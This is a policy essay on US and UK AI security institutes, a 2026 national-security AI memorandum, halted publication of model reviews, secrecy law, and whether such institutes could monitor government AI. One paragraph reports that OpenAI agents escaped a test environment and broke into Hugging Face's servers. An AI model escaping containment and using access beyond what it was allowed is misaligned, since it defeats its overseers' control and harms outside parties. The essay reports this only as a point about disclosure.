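Agencies must make sure, by contract or otherwise, that no company can switch off, degrade or secretly alter an AI system on which a mission depends. They must also end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, unless they grant a waiver of up to a year. The Pentagon had already tried to exclude Anthropic for limiting military use of its models. A judge later found that effort "illegal and baseless", according to FedScoop's *Trump administration attempts to punish, ban Anthropic were unlawful, judge rules* (2026).

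Other rules bar the agencies themselves from using AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or carry out "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities". The defense secretary had 90 days to update the department's directive on autonomous weapons and must review it every year. Other officials also had 90 days to write a policy on governing AI in national-security systems. The policy must include reporting requirements and follow the rules for civilian agencies as closely as is appropriate. A classified annex was to cover sensitive matters.

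*White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), by the Washington privacy organisation EPIC, dismisses the assurances about rights as "lip service". The surveillance clause does seem weak, because it rules out only surveillance that was already unlawful, and most arguments about surveillance are about what the law allows and who authorised it, often in secret. The reporting requirements could be more useful. If agencies have to write down how they use AI, an inspector general or a congressional committee can ask for the documents.

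The memorandum makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance and does not appoint an outside tester. The director of the NSA and the director of national intelligence were to draw up standard methods for testing AI in national-security work, then send them to two White House officials for review before any publication. The NSA has to test its own equipment and knows its own needs best, but it now also sets the threshold for dangerous commercial models, writes test methods for the government's secret systems and has orders to use such systems more widely. Trump did not address the memorandum to the commerce secretary.

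The centre's closest involvement with the government's own use of AI is civilian. It has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the government's purchasing agency, to support evaluations when agencies buy AI through a programme called USAi. These evaluations could show whether a model is accurate or secure enough to buy, but not how an agency later used it.

### The halt to publication

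A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that administration officials had told CAISI to stop publishing its model reviews while they put the order into effect. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, relaying the Journal's account, named the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, as one of those officials. The officials worried that people could misuse advanced models, including Anthropic's Mythos, for cyberattacks or biological weapons. CAISI was to keep testing models and sharing its results inside government.

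The account rests on unnamed sources. The White House did not deny it to the Journal, and a spokeswoman said only that many agencies contribute to the president's AI agenda. Some administration officials were unhappy with the order because they thought it gave a new group work the centre was already doing.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter to Cairncross and the president's science adviser dated 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He argued that open findings help researchers outside government build on one another's work. He also considered it a service to the country that the centre had shown American businesses the security weaknesses in models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. But Budd did not oppose the NSA's new role. He called the agency's cyber expertise "world-class" and accepted that foreign states might steal American AI or tamper with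 it. He asked that the two bodies work together and that the centre be allowed to publish "to the extent possible".

In August other members of Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, according to ABC News. ABC's November report that the centre had stopped publishing research was too sweeping. The centre's news list at NIST includes assessments of two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, which the company Z.ai released in June and August. It also includes guidance on preparing for incidents while training and testing AI, and a draft, open for public comment until February 2027, on measuring "uplift", meaning how much better a person does at a task with a model's help. Nothing listed since June assesses an American company's model, except possibly a joint exercise with the UK institute, for which the list names no model.

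This pattern has a fairly innocent explanation. Anyone can download and test the GLM models, so a government report on them gives away little, whereas the centre receives unreleased American models under confidentiality agreements. Its remit also includes looking for weaknesses in adversaries' systems. Even before June it had published little on American models, although it and the UK institute released a joint test of OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, so the halt cut off few reports. Still, American readers can now learn from their government about the flaws in Chinese AI, but not about those in the American models that their government is more likely to use.

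### The unpublished framework

On 3 August a White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was complete but would not describe it. The official reportedly acknowledged that the framework was not classified, but said "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Four days later Protect Democracy, a non-profit that campaigns against authoritarian government, requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act, the law that lets the public request federal records. On 1 September it sued the Treasury, the Commerce Department's export-control bureau and two White House offices, including Cairncross's.

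Protect Democracy asked for the framework, the names of the participants, the terms on which they take part and the legal authority for the programme. It also asked for the terms of GOLD EAGLE, a clearinghouse through which government and companies share information about software flaws. It did not ask for the NSA's benchmark or threshold, which it accepted were secret. On its case page, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release* (2026), the group agrees that the government should test advanced models rigorously. It objects that officials can decide which companies release products, and which customers get them first, under rules that neither Congress nor the public has seen.

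The complaint draws a contrast with OpenAI, whose models escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks OpenAI had published a 37-page technical report, and two independent research groups had published their own analysis of roughly 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. This shows that detailed disclosure about dangerous AI behaviour is possible, so the government could hardly argue that nobody can describe such matters safely. The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the incident was already public and OpenAI had invited the researchers in.

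The government answered on 30 October and withheld all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026), on a website that follows AI disputes, summarises the index in which officials had to describe each record and justify withholding it. Two of the records are seven pages each: the framework, dated 31 July, and a draft executive order from May, which the government cited as its only record on legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI companies naming the trusted partners who could use a covered model before its release. As of 6 November, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's grounds for withholding the records.

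The government withheld the framework partly under the national-security exemption, which applies only to properly classified records. That is hard to reconcile with what the official told reporters in August. The official may have been wrong or imprecise, or the framework may have been classified after someone requested it, which is allowed but harder under the usual rules than classifying it at the start. A judge could ask which of these happened.

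The undisclosed legal authority is a more serious gap than the unpublished framework for sharing models. A reader can probably guess what the seven-page framework contains, because section 3 of the order outlines it. But if officials don't disclose their legal basis, nobody outside government can tell whether they have the power to do what they are doing. A monitor that wanted to report on secret surveillance would face the same obstacle, and the government's claim to secrecy would be much stronger.

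### The government's reasons for secrecy

One argument for keeping test results secret is that they could help attackers. Breaking Defense reports that the newest models can find thousands of unknown flaws in widely used software faster than defenders can repair them. A detailed report on which models can break into which kinds of systems would help criminals choose a model. Similarly, published results on biological weapons could show a weapon-maker which model to use.

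The benchmark has to stay secret for separate reasons, which the order does not state. Once test questions are public, they end up in the training data for new models, and later scores mean little. A company that knew the threshold could also adjust a model to score just below it. The best tests of hacking ability may also use flaws or techniques that the NSA relies on in its operations, and publishing those tests would show foreign targets what to fix.

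Secrecy also protects those who cooperate. According to the government, the lists of trusted partners come from confidential customer lists that companies submitted for national-security purposes. A foreign intelligence service with those names would know which organisations held a powerful unreleased model and might try to steal it from the least careful. Companies also hand over models voluntarily. Some would stop if they expected officials to publish their products' weaknesses before release, and the government would then know less. The order promises developers confidentiality for this reason, and the government also relied on laws that protect commercial secrets and shared cyber information. The Congressional Research Service raises the concern that collecting so many model details in federal systems makes those systems a target.

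Lastly, the government claimed protection for presidential communications, internal deliberation and lawyers' advice. Officials will write down fewer of their early thoughts if they expect them to become public.

Most of the case for secrecy is persuasive. It justifies hiding the test questions, the detailed results for unreleased models and, for a while, the partners' names. It is much weaker for the framework. The complaint alleges that AI companies have already seen the text, and a description of who submits what to whom would teach a hacker very little. The government could also publish an unclassified statement of its legal authority without releasing its lawyers' advice. The centre used to publish test findings in general terms, which is a reasonable compromise, and it could delay publication until companies had fixed the flaws. The government has not explained why a summary or a delay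 would be too dangerous, and it told Protect Democracy that it could not safely separate out even part of any record for release.

### The intelligence director's task force

The NSA wants access to models beyond those that its director labels as covered. DiMolfetta (2026) reports in *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* that in late August the agency's deputy director said it wanted access to "all" AI models, but did not say which companies were taking part in the voluntary programme. Wider access would have a practical use, since the NSA cannot tell whether a model crosses the threshold without testing it. But intercepting communications is also one of the NSA's main jobs, and there is no public list of participants to help outsiders judge how much access the NSA has gained.

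On 4 October Trump gave another intelligence official a leading role in AI policy, naming Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to head a new Super Intelligence Force that would coordinate the federal effort on AI. The other named members were the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which protects consumers, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the government's personnel office, according to ABC News' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead a new federal* (2026). The group reports to Trump and the chief of staff. Its members come from outside the military and intelligence agencies as well as from within them, and Trump said it would consult consumers, public-interest groups and religious organisations. The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump did not say what powers the group would have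 or who would oversee it.

Clayton also oversees the intelligence agencies that must adopt AI under Memorandum 11, and shares responsibility for their test methods. A critical report on how those agencies use AI would therefore reflect badly on the official who coordinates AI policy for the whole government. None of the four members Trump named was from NIST.

The task force's name comes from Trump's preference for "super intelligence" over "artificial intelligence". Federal bodies adopted the term even though some experts consider it more aspirational than accurate, according to *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon* (Terrill, 2026). By mid-October CAISI had become CAISSI, with much the same remit. The Pentagon's AI office, a founding member of TRAINS, also changed its name. Experts have since urged it to tell the public as much about its work as it used to, according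 to *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026).

The arrangement under which the centre's staff now report to the White House is informal, according to two unnamed former officials cited by ABC News. Critics fear that officials could soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money, which it badly needs. Both could easily happen. With more money, the centre could test more models, but unless the June order lapses, it would still need the White House's permission to publish its findings.

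## The case that these ties rule the institutes out

The argument is that a body cannot credibly report on the intelligence agencies if it relies on them for its evidence, its clearances and much of its expertise. Hardly anyone seems to have made this argument in full about the UK institute or the US centre. Most critics of the ties object to something narrower, such as secret test results or a remit that leaves out bias.

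### What the critics object to

Aya Ibrahim of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the big AI companies, comes closest to making the full argument. Commenting on the unpublished American framework for reviewing models, Ibrahim said that if companies were building harmful capabilities and governments were using them, "we wouldn't know". Speaking for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, Guariglia (2026) similarly complains in *Statement of Matthew Guariglia* that secrecy around national-security AI hides surveillance uses, "including against Americans", from people who sue the government and from independent reviewers.

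Other critics who worry about state use of AI want a different body to oversee it. Faiza Patel, a specialist in surveillance law at New York University's Brennan Center, proposed in Just Security's *An Oversight Model for AI in National Security* that Congress either expand the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an existing federal watchdog, or create a new one. Miranda Bogen, in an *Opening Statement* to that board, wanted it or a similar agency to make sure that intelligence agencies do not "grade their own homework". In Britain, Mackenzie-Gray Scott (2026), in *AI and the Public Sector*, a paper for the Open Rights Group, calls for an authority that is independent of government and industry, has enforcement powers and answers to Parliament. It would oversee a public sector with more than 1,500 AI contracts, worth a reported £3.35 billion.

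In *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* (2026), Merve Hickok, who runs the Center for AI and Digital Policy, mostly objects to secret testing. Hickok points out that the order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor. In one passage, Hickok turns to the state itself, noting that the order gives the NSA early access to systems trained on vast amounts of data about ordinary citizens but does not mention privacy or civil liberties. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities in Support of Plaintiff's Motion* (2026), filed in its lawsuit over the framework, addresses only the review of commercial models. It argues that each new release is reviewed under undisclosed rules that outsiders cannot examine in time to matter.

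The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) describes weakness and political interference at security agencies. The administration had cut a third of the staff at CISA, the civilian cyber-defence agency, and purged the NSA's leadership. The Brennan Center wants Congress to fund an independent authority, but that authority would test and perhaps license companies' models rather than monitor the government's own use of AI.

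British critics have mainly objected to the UK institute's narrower scope. When the government renamed it in 2025, Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, was "deeply concerned" that bias was no longer a focus, according to The Independent's *Experts 'deeply concerned' as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. Andrew Dudfield of the fact-checking charity Full Fact called the change a "disappointing downgrade" of ethics.

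Two of these groups have encouraged the UK institute to examine the government's AI. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024) suggested that the UK institute study systems the government was piloting, such as Red Box, an assistant for officials. In *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition* (2025), Heidy Khlaaf, AI Now's chief AI scientist, welcomed the partnership with Dstl, the defence laboratory, as a sign that the institute might investigate military AI. Khlaaf feared that superficial tests would give such systems a "clean chit", and asked for insulation from industry without mentioning the state. Neither group seems to have thought then that ties to government disqualified the institute, although both wrote before it moved to the Cabinet Office.

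### The agencies hold the evidence

Without a legal right to an intelligence agency's logs, contracts and legal advice, an institute would see only what the agency chose to show. Suppose it asked GCHQ about a system for searching intercepted messages, and GCHQ supplied records of 500 searches from a month when the system had worked properly. Because GCHQ had picked the month, the institute could check all 500 carefully and still mislead the public.

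Khlaaf and Myers West (2025) say in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that military AI combines two kinds of secrecy. Companies hide how they built a model, and armed forces classify how they use it. They also doubt that the institutes' usual tests would help, since a model's score on general tasks does not show whether it is fit for a particular military job, and they criticise the UK institute for relying on such tests. They describe an Israeli algorithm that used mobile-phone data to estimate how many civilians were in an area, but ignored phones that were switched off and children who had none. Testing a model on its own would not reveal that mistake, because a tester would have to know what data the army was using, and armies classify that kind of information.

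This obstacle is serious, but the ties did not create it, since a university or a campaign group would have even less evidence. The ties do harm if staff get used to accepting whatever their partners offer, or if readers assume that an institute so close to the agencies must have seen everything.

### Secrecy law and the right to publish

An institute that obtained secret evidence would still need permission to publish it. Officials would check the text first and could insist on cuts because secrecy law makes unauthorised disclosure a crime.

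Britain's main secrecy law, the Official Secrets Act 1989, makes it an offence for government contractors and civil servants, including those at the UK institute, to make an unauthorised and damaging disclosure about security, intelligence, defence or international relations. For members of the intelligence agencies, prosecutors do not have to prove that a disclosure about security or intelligence did any damage. A minister can extend this stricter rule by written notice to other people whose work is connected with the agencies. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

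The law provides no defence that a disclosure was in the public interest. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, confirmed this in 2002 in the case of David Shayler, a former MI5 officer who had given documents to a newspaper. The Law Commission, which advises on legal reform, recommended such a defence in 2020, but the government left it out of the National Security Act 2023.

The Freedom of Information Act 2000 does little to loosen these rules. Section 23 exempts information that came from, or relates to, a listed security body, such as MI5 or GCHQ. This exemption is absolute, so officials do not have to weigh the public interest in disclosure, as they do under section 24, which exempts other information where national security requires it. A journalist who asked for the institute's tests of a police force's face-recognition system would have some chance of getting them, but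 a request for its tests of a GCHQ system would almost certainly fail, whatever the results showed. Officials can also refuse to confirm or deny that they hold the information.

Americans given access to classified information sign a nondisclosure agreement, Standard Form 312, which normally binds them for life. People with access to the most sensitive intelligence sign another, which requires them to submit related writing, including fiction, for review before they show it to anyone without clearance. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take a former CIA officer's earnings from a book he published without review, although the government accepted for the purposes of the case that the book revealed nothing classified. People who leak secrets can also face up to ten years in prison under the Espionage Act.

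The US Freedom of Information Act exempts properly classified records, as well as information that other laws protect. One of those laws, from 1959, lets the NSA withhold almost anything about its organisation and activities. Executive Order 13526, signed in 2009, forbids officials from classifying information to hide a crime or avoid embarrassment. This rule is of limited help because someone first has to suspect a violation, and judges usually defer to the agencies on secrecy.

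None of these laws stops a government from publishing. The British Act punishes disclosure without lawful authority, and Parliament could give the UK institute that authority, with a judge to settle disputes over redactions. But neither institute has a right to publish now, and in June 2026 White House officials reportedly told the US centre to stop publishing its model reviews. Under current rules, the critics are right that a monitor inside either institute would publish only what other officials allowed.

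### What an employee could lawfully do

Suppose a security-cleared tester at the UK institute found evidence that an intelligence agency was searching citizens' messages without a warrant. The tester could tell a manager or one of the department's nominated officers, and then complain to the Civil Service Commission, which hears appeals under the civil service's code of conduct.

The tester could also go directly to the Investigatory Powers Commissioner, the senior judge who oversees official surveillance. Section 237 of the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 lifts duties of confidence, and most other legal restrictions, for anyone who gives the commissioner information relevant to that role. This route probably would not help someone worried about police cameras that openly scan faces in the street, because the commissioner deals mainly with covert powers.

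The tester could be prosecuted for telling a newspaper or a backbench MP. Employment law would not protect the tester's job either, because Britain's whistleblowing rules do not cover a disclosure that is itself a crime.

An employee of the US centre could go to an inspector general, the internal watchdog of a department or agency, or to the Office of Special Counsel, which handles whistleblowing by federal staff. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports to either, even if they contain classified information. It also protects some classified reports to Congress, but not if an intelligence agency classified the material, as the NSA probably would have done here. An employee who thought officials had classified something merely to hide wrongdoing could also formally challenge the classification.

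Federal law forbids an agency to withdraw an employee's security clearance as punishment for a protected report. But the employee has to appeal within the executive branch, and since the Supreme Court's decision in *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), judges have mostly refused to review an agency's reasons for withdrawing a clearance.

In both countries, then, employees can lawfully report the facts to someone with the power to investigate, but they cannot lawfully make secret evidence public themselves.

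### Reliance on the agencies' goodwill

A monitor has to be willing to annoy the agencies it watches, but the institutes can't do much of their main work without those agencies. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology acknowledged this dependence when it founded the UK institute, saying that only governments can run national-security evaluations because these "require access to very sensitive knowledge". The AI Security Institute still had the director of GCHQ on its advisory board in 2024, after growing from a small taskforce into a permanent body.

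An institute might need Dstl's weapons specialists for eight of its ten main projects when a ninth project finds a serious fault in the Ministry of Defence's targeting software. Even without a threat from the ministry, the head of the institute would know that the specialists could become unavailable. The head would also have a good public-safety reason to keep them, because without their help the institute might miss a model that can design a nerve agent. Softening one paragraph about the software could therefore seem responsible.

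The institute's dealings with AI companies are a partial test of this worry, because it needs their goodwill just as much. Before OpenAI released GPT-5, the institute found more than a dozen weaknesses that could have helped users develop biological weapons, according to *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*, an article from the Washington think tank CEPA. OpenAI fixed them all before release. So an institute can report bad news to a partner it depends on. But OpenAI wanted to know about those weaknesses and could fix them before the public saw the product. An agency that had broken the law would have much less reason to welcome the institute's findings.

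### Careers that depend on clearances

Individual researchers face the same pressure. A researcher on the UK institute's chemical and biological team who loses a clearance can lose the job, and perhaps the chance of similar work elsewhere, since most employers who need a specialist in nerve agents are governments or their contractors. This risk can deter researchers from a public row with GCHQ even if officials never abuse the vetting system, because researchers can't tell how a vetting officer would view it.

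The argument is weaker for the institute's AI engineers, some of whom need no vetting. Many could earn more at a private company, and their skills do not depend on state secrets, so in one respect they would be unusually hard to intimidate. But the engineers with the least to lose are also the least likely to see secret evidence of wrongdoing.

### A remit built around threats to the state

The critics' point about scope is more relevant to monitoring than their own examples suggest. Rishi Sunak's government founded the UK institute to examine "all the risks", from bias and misinformation to the most extreme dangers. In a letter to the Commons science committee after the renaming, Kyle described two sources of danger: malicious people who misuse AI models, and the models themselves. Neither category covers a government department that lawfully buys a model and then uses it unfairly.

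Birtwistle cited scandals over biased AI in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain as a warning. In the best-known Dutch scandal, tax officials used a risk-scoring system that treated foreign nationality as a sign of possible childcare-benefit fraud, and the authorities wrongly accused thousands of parents. An institute that looked only for attackers or for models that escape human control would have had no reason to investigate, because no terrorist or hostile state took part and the software did what officials had built it to do.

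*From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026), a study of AI governance, argues that the change from "safety" to "security" left the people affected by AI with fewer ways to challenge it. The study also rates the UK institute's accountability as "adequate", because the institute publishes evaluations and shares its testing software. The rating is fair for the institute's openness about commercial models, but it does not settle whether the institute could be as open about GCHQ.

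A narrow remit is the easiest of these problems to fix. A minister could widen it by letter, though only a statute would make the change last.

### Actual conflicts and apparent ones

A tie to a security agency can create an actual conflict of interest, meaning a reason to reach one conclusion rather than another, or only the appearance of one. English courts test for the appearance of bias by asking whether a fair-minded and informed observer would see a real possibility that the decision-maker was biased (*Porter v Magill*, House of Lords, 2001). The test was designed for judges and public decision-makers, but it works reasonably well for these institutes.

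Having GCHQ's director on the advisory board would probably fail that test if the institute were reporting on GCHQ, even if the director did not comment on the report. The institute could resolve that apparent conflict by changing the board. The Home Office tie is more serious on some subjects. The institute helped shape the law on testing for AI-generated child abuse images, so it would be judging its own advice if it assessed how well that law worked. It has no such stake in the Home Office's immigration software, although it would still have a reason to avoid displeasing a partner.

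The usual remedy for a conflict of interest is recusal, in which the conflicted person steps aside. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked in the committee's letter *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026) whether a conflict could ever be too significant for recusal. She was asking about Matt Clifford, who planned to keep chairing ARIA, a public research funder, while working for Anthropic. Recusal would sometimes help the institutes even less. Although a chemist with links to the Ministry of Defence can stay out of a study of the ministry's software, a whole institute cannot step aside from the government that funds it. The US centre has the clearest actual conflict, because its staff report informally to the White House, which also directs the agencies that a monitor would examine.

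### Separate subjects and ordinary political pressure

Defenders can reply that the institutes' security ties concern outside threats. Working with Dstl on nerve agents gives nobody an obvious reason to hide mistakes in police face recognition. The same goes for most of the US centre's partners. A nuclear-weapons laboratory in the Energy Department has little at stake in how border officers use AI, and the National Institutes of Health have even less.

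This reply is convincing only where the institute's partner and the agency under examination are different bodies with different interests. GCHQ, the NSA and the Home Office fill both roles, because they work with the institutes against outside threats and a monitor would also have to examine them. An institute could put monitoring and joint work in separate teams with separate funding, so that the people who criticise GCHQ do not need its help with their next project. That would protect the monitoring team, but the institute's director would still be responsible for both teams.

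The other reply is that ministers put pressure on civilian bodies too. *Burnham's First Week Redraws the Map of UK Tech Governance* (Ball, 2026) describes the reorganisation that moved the UK institute in Burnham's first week in office. Security ties had no obvious part in that decision. Bodies outside ministries can face such pressure as well. *Turing to 'step up' defence work after government pressure* (Packer) reports that the Alan Turing Institute, a research charity that relies on public money, agreed to do more defence work after the government pressed it to. Cutting every link to GCHQ would therefore not make the UK institute independent.

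Staff at an ordinary department can usually prove to an outsider that a minister has distorted their findings. If a health minister withholds unwelcome figures on waiting times, hospitals still have them, and a journalist can request them. But when an official removes a paragraph from a study of secret surveillance, the people who know what it said may go to prison for repeating it. Even if the political pressure is no stronger in the secret case, the public is much less likely to find out that it worked.

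## The case that oversight needs security access

A watchdog without security clearances avoids most of these pressures, but it cannot read classified files. The institutes already employ people who hold clearances and understand AI systems, and few other public bodies can offer both. On this view, the institutes' ties to GCHQ and the NSA help qualify them to monitor those agencies.

Hardly anyone has argued that AI security institutes need security access to oversee their own governments. Officials who defend the institutes' ties to national-security agencies usually cite the testing of commercial models for dangers such as nerve agents, which doesn't show that the same arrangement would work for monitoring governments. The best support for the broader claim that oversight needs security access comes from American legal scholars who were writing about presidents, secrecy and other kinds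 of watchdog. Applying their work to AI institutes extends it beyond what they argued.

### What an outsider cannot see

Ashley Deeks, a law professor at the University of Virginia, writes in *The Double Black Box* (2025) that national-security decisions are among the most consequential a government makes and generally the least open to the public. An outsider who studies only public systems may therefore study the wrong ones. The FBI and the Department of Homeland Security publish inventories of some of their AI systems, but the rules for those inventories apply to systems outside national security, as Patel (2025) notes in *Peering into the ‘Double Black Box’ of National Security and AI*, a review of Deeks's book.

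Suppose a government runs 50 AI systems, ten of them secret. A monitor without security clearance examines the other 40, finds faults in three, and truthfully reports that most of the systems it saw work well. Many readers will conclude that the government's AI works well in general. But the secret ten may include the systems that select whose messages to read or which buildings to bomb, so the report could raise public confidence in the government's AI without telling the public anything about those systems.

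The claim that oversight needs security access is a little overstated. A monitor without clearances could still examine many government uses of AI, including systems like the one used for Dutch childcare benefits and the face recognition that police often use in the street. It would be unable to monitor only intelligence and military uses, where skill can't make up for not seeing the logs.

Access might prevent mistakes as well as expose them. In *Secrecy Surrogates* (2020), Deeks describes how governments use secrecy to hide bad policies, incompetence and lawbreaking, or to avoid having to defend a decision. Secrecy can also cause errors, because fewer people can ask officials to explain themselves. Deeks wrote in *Secret Reason-Giving* (2019) that having to give public reasons can improve decisions and deter abuse. A sceptic with security clearance could bring some of that benefit to decisions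 that officials cannot explain in public, even if the sceptic published nothing.

David Pozen, a law professor at Columbia, calls a secret "deep" when a small group of similar officials hides even the fact that it is hiding something, and "shallow" when the public knows that it is being denied particular information (Pozen, in *Deep Secrecy*). Deeks builds on this to argue for letting in more people, of more kinds, so the sceptic's background matters. An AI engineer who has never worked in intelligence differs from the usual reader of these files. Even if the engineer's institute could publish only that a secret face-matching system existed, the secret would become shallower and Parliament could start asking about it.

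### Mistakes that lawyers and legislators miss

Deeks's 2025 book takes its title from two kinds of opacity. Outsiders cannot see into a classified programme, and even the people inside it often cannot tell how an AI system reached its answer. According to Patel, Deeks shows in some detail how this defeats the usual overseers. Government lawyers will struggle to trace the data behind a system, especially if a contractor trained it. Legislators may not know why an AI weapon failed, how much it did without a human, or whether an important intelligence report came from AI tools, so they may not know which incidents to investigate.

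A technical expert could find problems that a lawyer would miss. In a hypothetical case, the law lets an agency read certain messages without a warrant if it reasonably believes that the target is abroad. An AI system estimates each target's location, and the agency's rule is to proceed only when the system is at least 90 percent confident that the target is abroad. A lawyer reads the rule, sees that analysts follow it, and approves. An engineer checks 500 targets whom the system cleared and whose real location the agency later established, and finds that 150 were in the country all along. The system's error rate is 30 percent when it should be at most 10 percent, perhaps because the contractor trained it on old phone records. No document that the lawyer saw would have revealed the problem.

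Such a case could affect many people. The American programme that collects foreigners' messages without individual warrants had nearly 300,000 targets in 2024, according to Patel, and it also picks up their messages with Americans. Patel sees another problem with Deeks's proposal that agencies notify Congress about certain uses of AI, as they do about covert operations. A covert operation is a distinct event, whereas an AI system that supports battlefield commanders may run continuously, so someone with technical knowledge has to decide which of its outputs must be reported.

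Deeks also suggests an expert oversight board, perhaps modelled on the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board. Patel, who has proposed expanding that board, calls this kind of oversight "critical" and describes it as inside the executive branch but independent, with access to classified information. The board has already reported on face recognition at airports.

This is the closest either of them comes in the review to proposing a security-cleared AI institute that monitors the state. But the board's main job would be oversight, and neither the proposal nor Patel's endorsement extends to a body that mainly tests companies' models alongside the agencies it would oversee. Their case for technical knowledge and access supports giving the institutes an oversight role, though their case for independence weighs against it.

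### One part of government checking another

Neal Katyal, a Georgetown law professor, argued that parts of the executive could restrain one another. He had just won a Supreme Court case against President George W. Bush's military tribunals, and he thought Congress had mostly failed to restrain the president after the attacks of September 2001. His summary of the idea, *Toward Internal Separation of Powers* (2006), calls these internal checks "second-best". Katyal wanted agencies to have overlapping duties, so that they would have to persuade each other. He also wanted career officials to have protection from retaliation and a way to register dissent, such as the State Department's channel for cables that disagree with policy. Agencies would report regularly to Congress, and a neutral official would settle legal disputes between them.

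An AI institute could provide overlapping oversight by testing an intelligence agency's systems itself. If the agency said that its face-matching system made one mistake in 1,000 searches and the institute measured one in 50, someone would have to explain the difference. The United States has been moving away from such overlap. The NSA leads the assessment of commercial models' hacking abilities, which leaves less room for a second opinion even on that narrower matter.

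Katyal objected that the Office of Legal Counsel, the Justice Department unit that advises the president on the law, also settles legal disputes between agencies. He thought the two jobs were incompatible because "no one wants an advisor who has ruled against him as an adjudicator". The UK institute would have a similar conflict as a monitor, because it would be judging the ministers it advises. Katyal wanted a separate official to settle disputes, but would still have let the president overrule that official. Internal checks can usefully put a disagreement on record, but the head of the government can still ignore it.

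Jack Goldsmith, a Harvard professor who had run that same office under Bush, was more optimistic. His book *Power and Constraint* (2012) argues that law and politics constrained Bush and Barack Obama far more than most scholars believed. Courts, Congress, journalists, campaigners, and the government's own lawyers and inspectors all pushed back. Goldsmith calls this a "synopticon", in which many people watch one. According to the Federation of American Scientists' 2012 review of the book, everyone he interviewed, inside government and out, felt they were on the losing side. Goldsmith took this as a healthy sign and called the result "a harmonious system of mutual frustration".

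This is probably the most helpful theory for an AI institute, because it doesn't require any single watcher to see everything or be fully independent. An institute with partial access and divided loyalties could still notice a faulty AI system that a court or a newspaper would miss. But Goldsmith was describing what had happened to two presidents, and did not claim that the watchers had restrained them by the right amount.

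Katyal (2013) disagreed in *Stochastic Constraint*, a review of the book, arguing that checks that come after the event are unpredictable and favour a president who acts first and bargains later. Secret actions also cannot start the public conversation that such checks rely on. Goldsmith answered that presidents anticipate objections and often hold back because of them. An agency may well be more careful when an engineer is due to read its logs later, but only if it believes the engineer will actually get them.

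The system also needs overseers who can keep their jobs. Goldsmith has since written, in *Inspectors General in Trump 2.0*, that Trump removed around 20 inspectors general. In *Trump Is the Law for the Executive Branch*, he wrote that the firing of three senior military lawyers was part of an effort to weaken legal obstacles inside the government. The US centre's staff already report informally to the White House and would be at least as exposed to dismissal.

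### Why an institute has less leverage than an outsider

*Secrecy Surrogates* seems to offer the best support for having the institutes monitor their governments' use of AI, because it concerns bodies that see secrets while working with the security agencies. Deeks argues that technology companies, state and local governments, and foreign allies stand in for a public that cannot see secrets. They know things the government needs, such as how a hacker got into a company's network, so officials have to share intelligence with them and persuade them that it is sound. Unlike leakers, these groups can object without revealing secrets.

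Deeks says this works only "as long as the Executive requires their cooperation". A company can refuse to help or go to court, as Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows. The UK institute cannot sue the Cabinet Office, and a minister can order it to cooperate. Its engineers could resign, and the government would find them hard to replace, but they could use that threat only once. The US centre has even less leverage, because the NSA can test models itself.

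The UK institute resembles one of these surrogates, a foreign ally, in its dealings with Washington. Deeks expects allies to press for accurate intelligence and legal conduct, partly because their own courts may examine what they did with the United States. But allies also fear losing American cooperation if they press too hard, and the institute learned in September 2026 how easily Washington could interrupt its access to models. Even if the institute did press Washington, it would be checking the American government, and the question here is whether it could monitor the British one.

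Deeks's surrogates also differ from a monitor in how public their objections are. Deeks sees their ability to object privately as an advantage, and notes that allies have little reason to push for publication. An institute that kept its objections private might stop some bad decisions, but the public would have to take its word for that.

### Sagar's dilemma

In *Secrets and Leaks*, the political theorist Rahul Sagar argues that a state needs secrecy to protect itself but can also use it to hide wrongdoing, and that only someone who sees the secrets can tell which is happening. If the government appoints an overseer to examine them, the public cannot see how the overseer decides. Sagar thinks this problem has no fully satisfactory solution.

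In *Rahul Sagar's "Secrets and Leaks"* (2013), a blog post about one page of that book, Sagar considers a "secrecy regulator", a court or panel of experts that would rule on which classified information the president must share with Congress. Sagar doubts that outsiders would know enough about politics to tell a cover-up from delicate diplomacy, or that anyone could weigh the harm of disclosure objectively. Politicians would also be tempted to capture the regulator. If its members worked in secret, Sagar asks, "how can we ascertain their disinterestedness?" Sagar's example is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which approves American spying in secret. Critics began to question the court itself after Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, leaked details of programmes it had approved.

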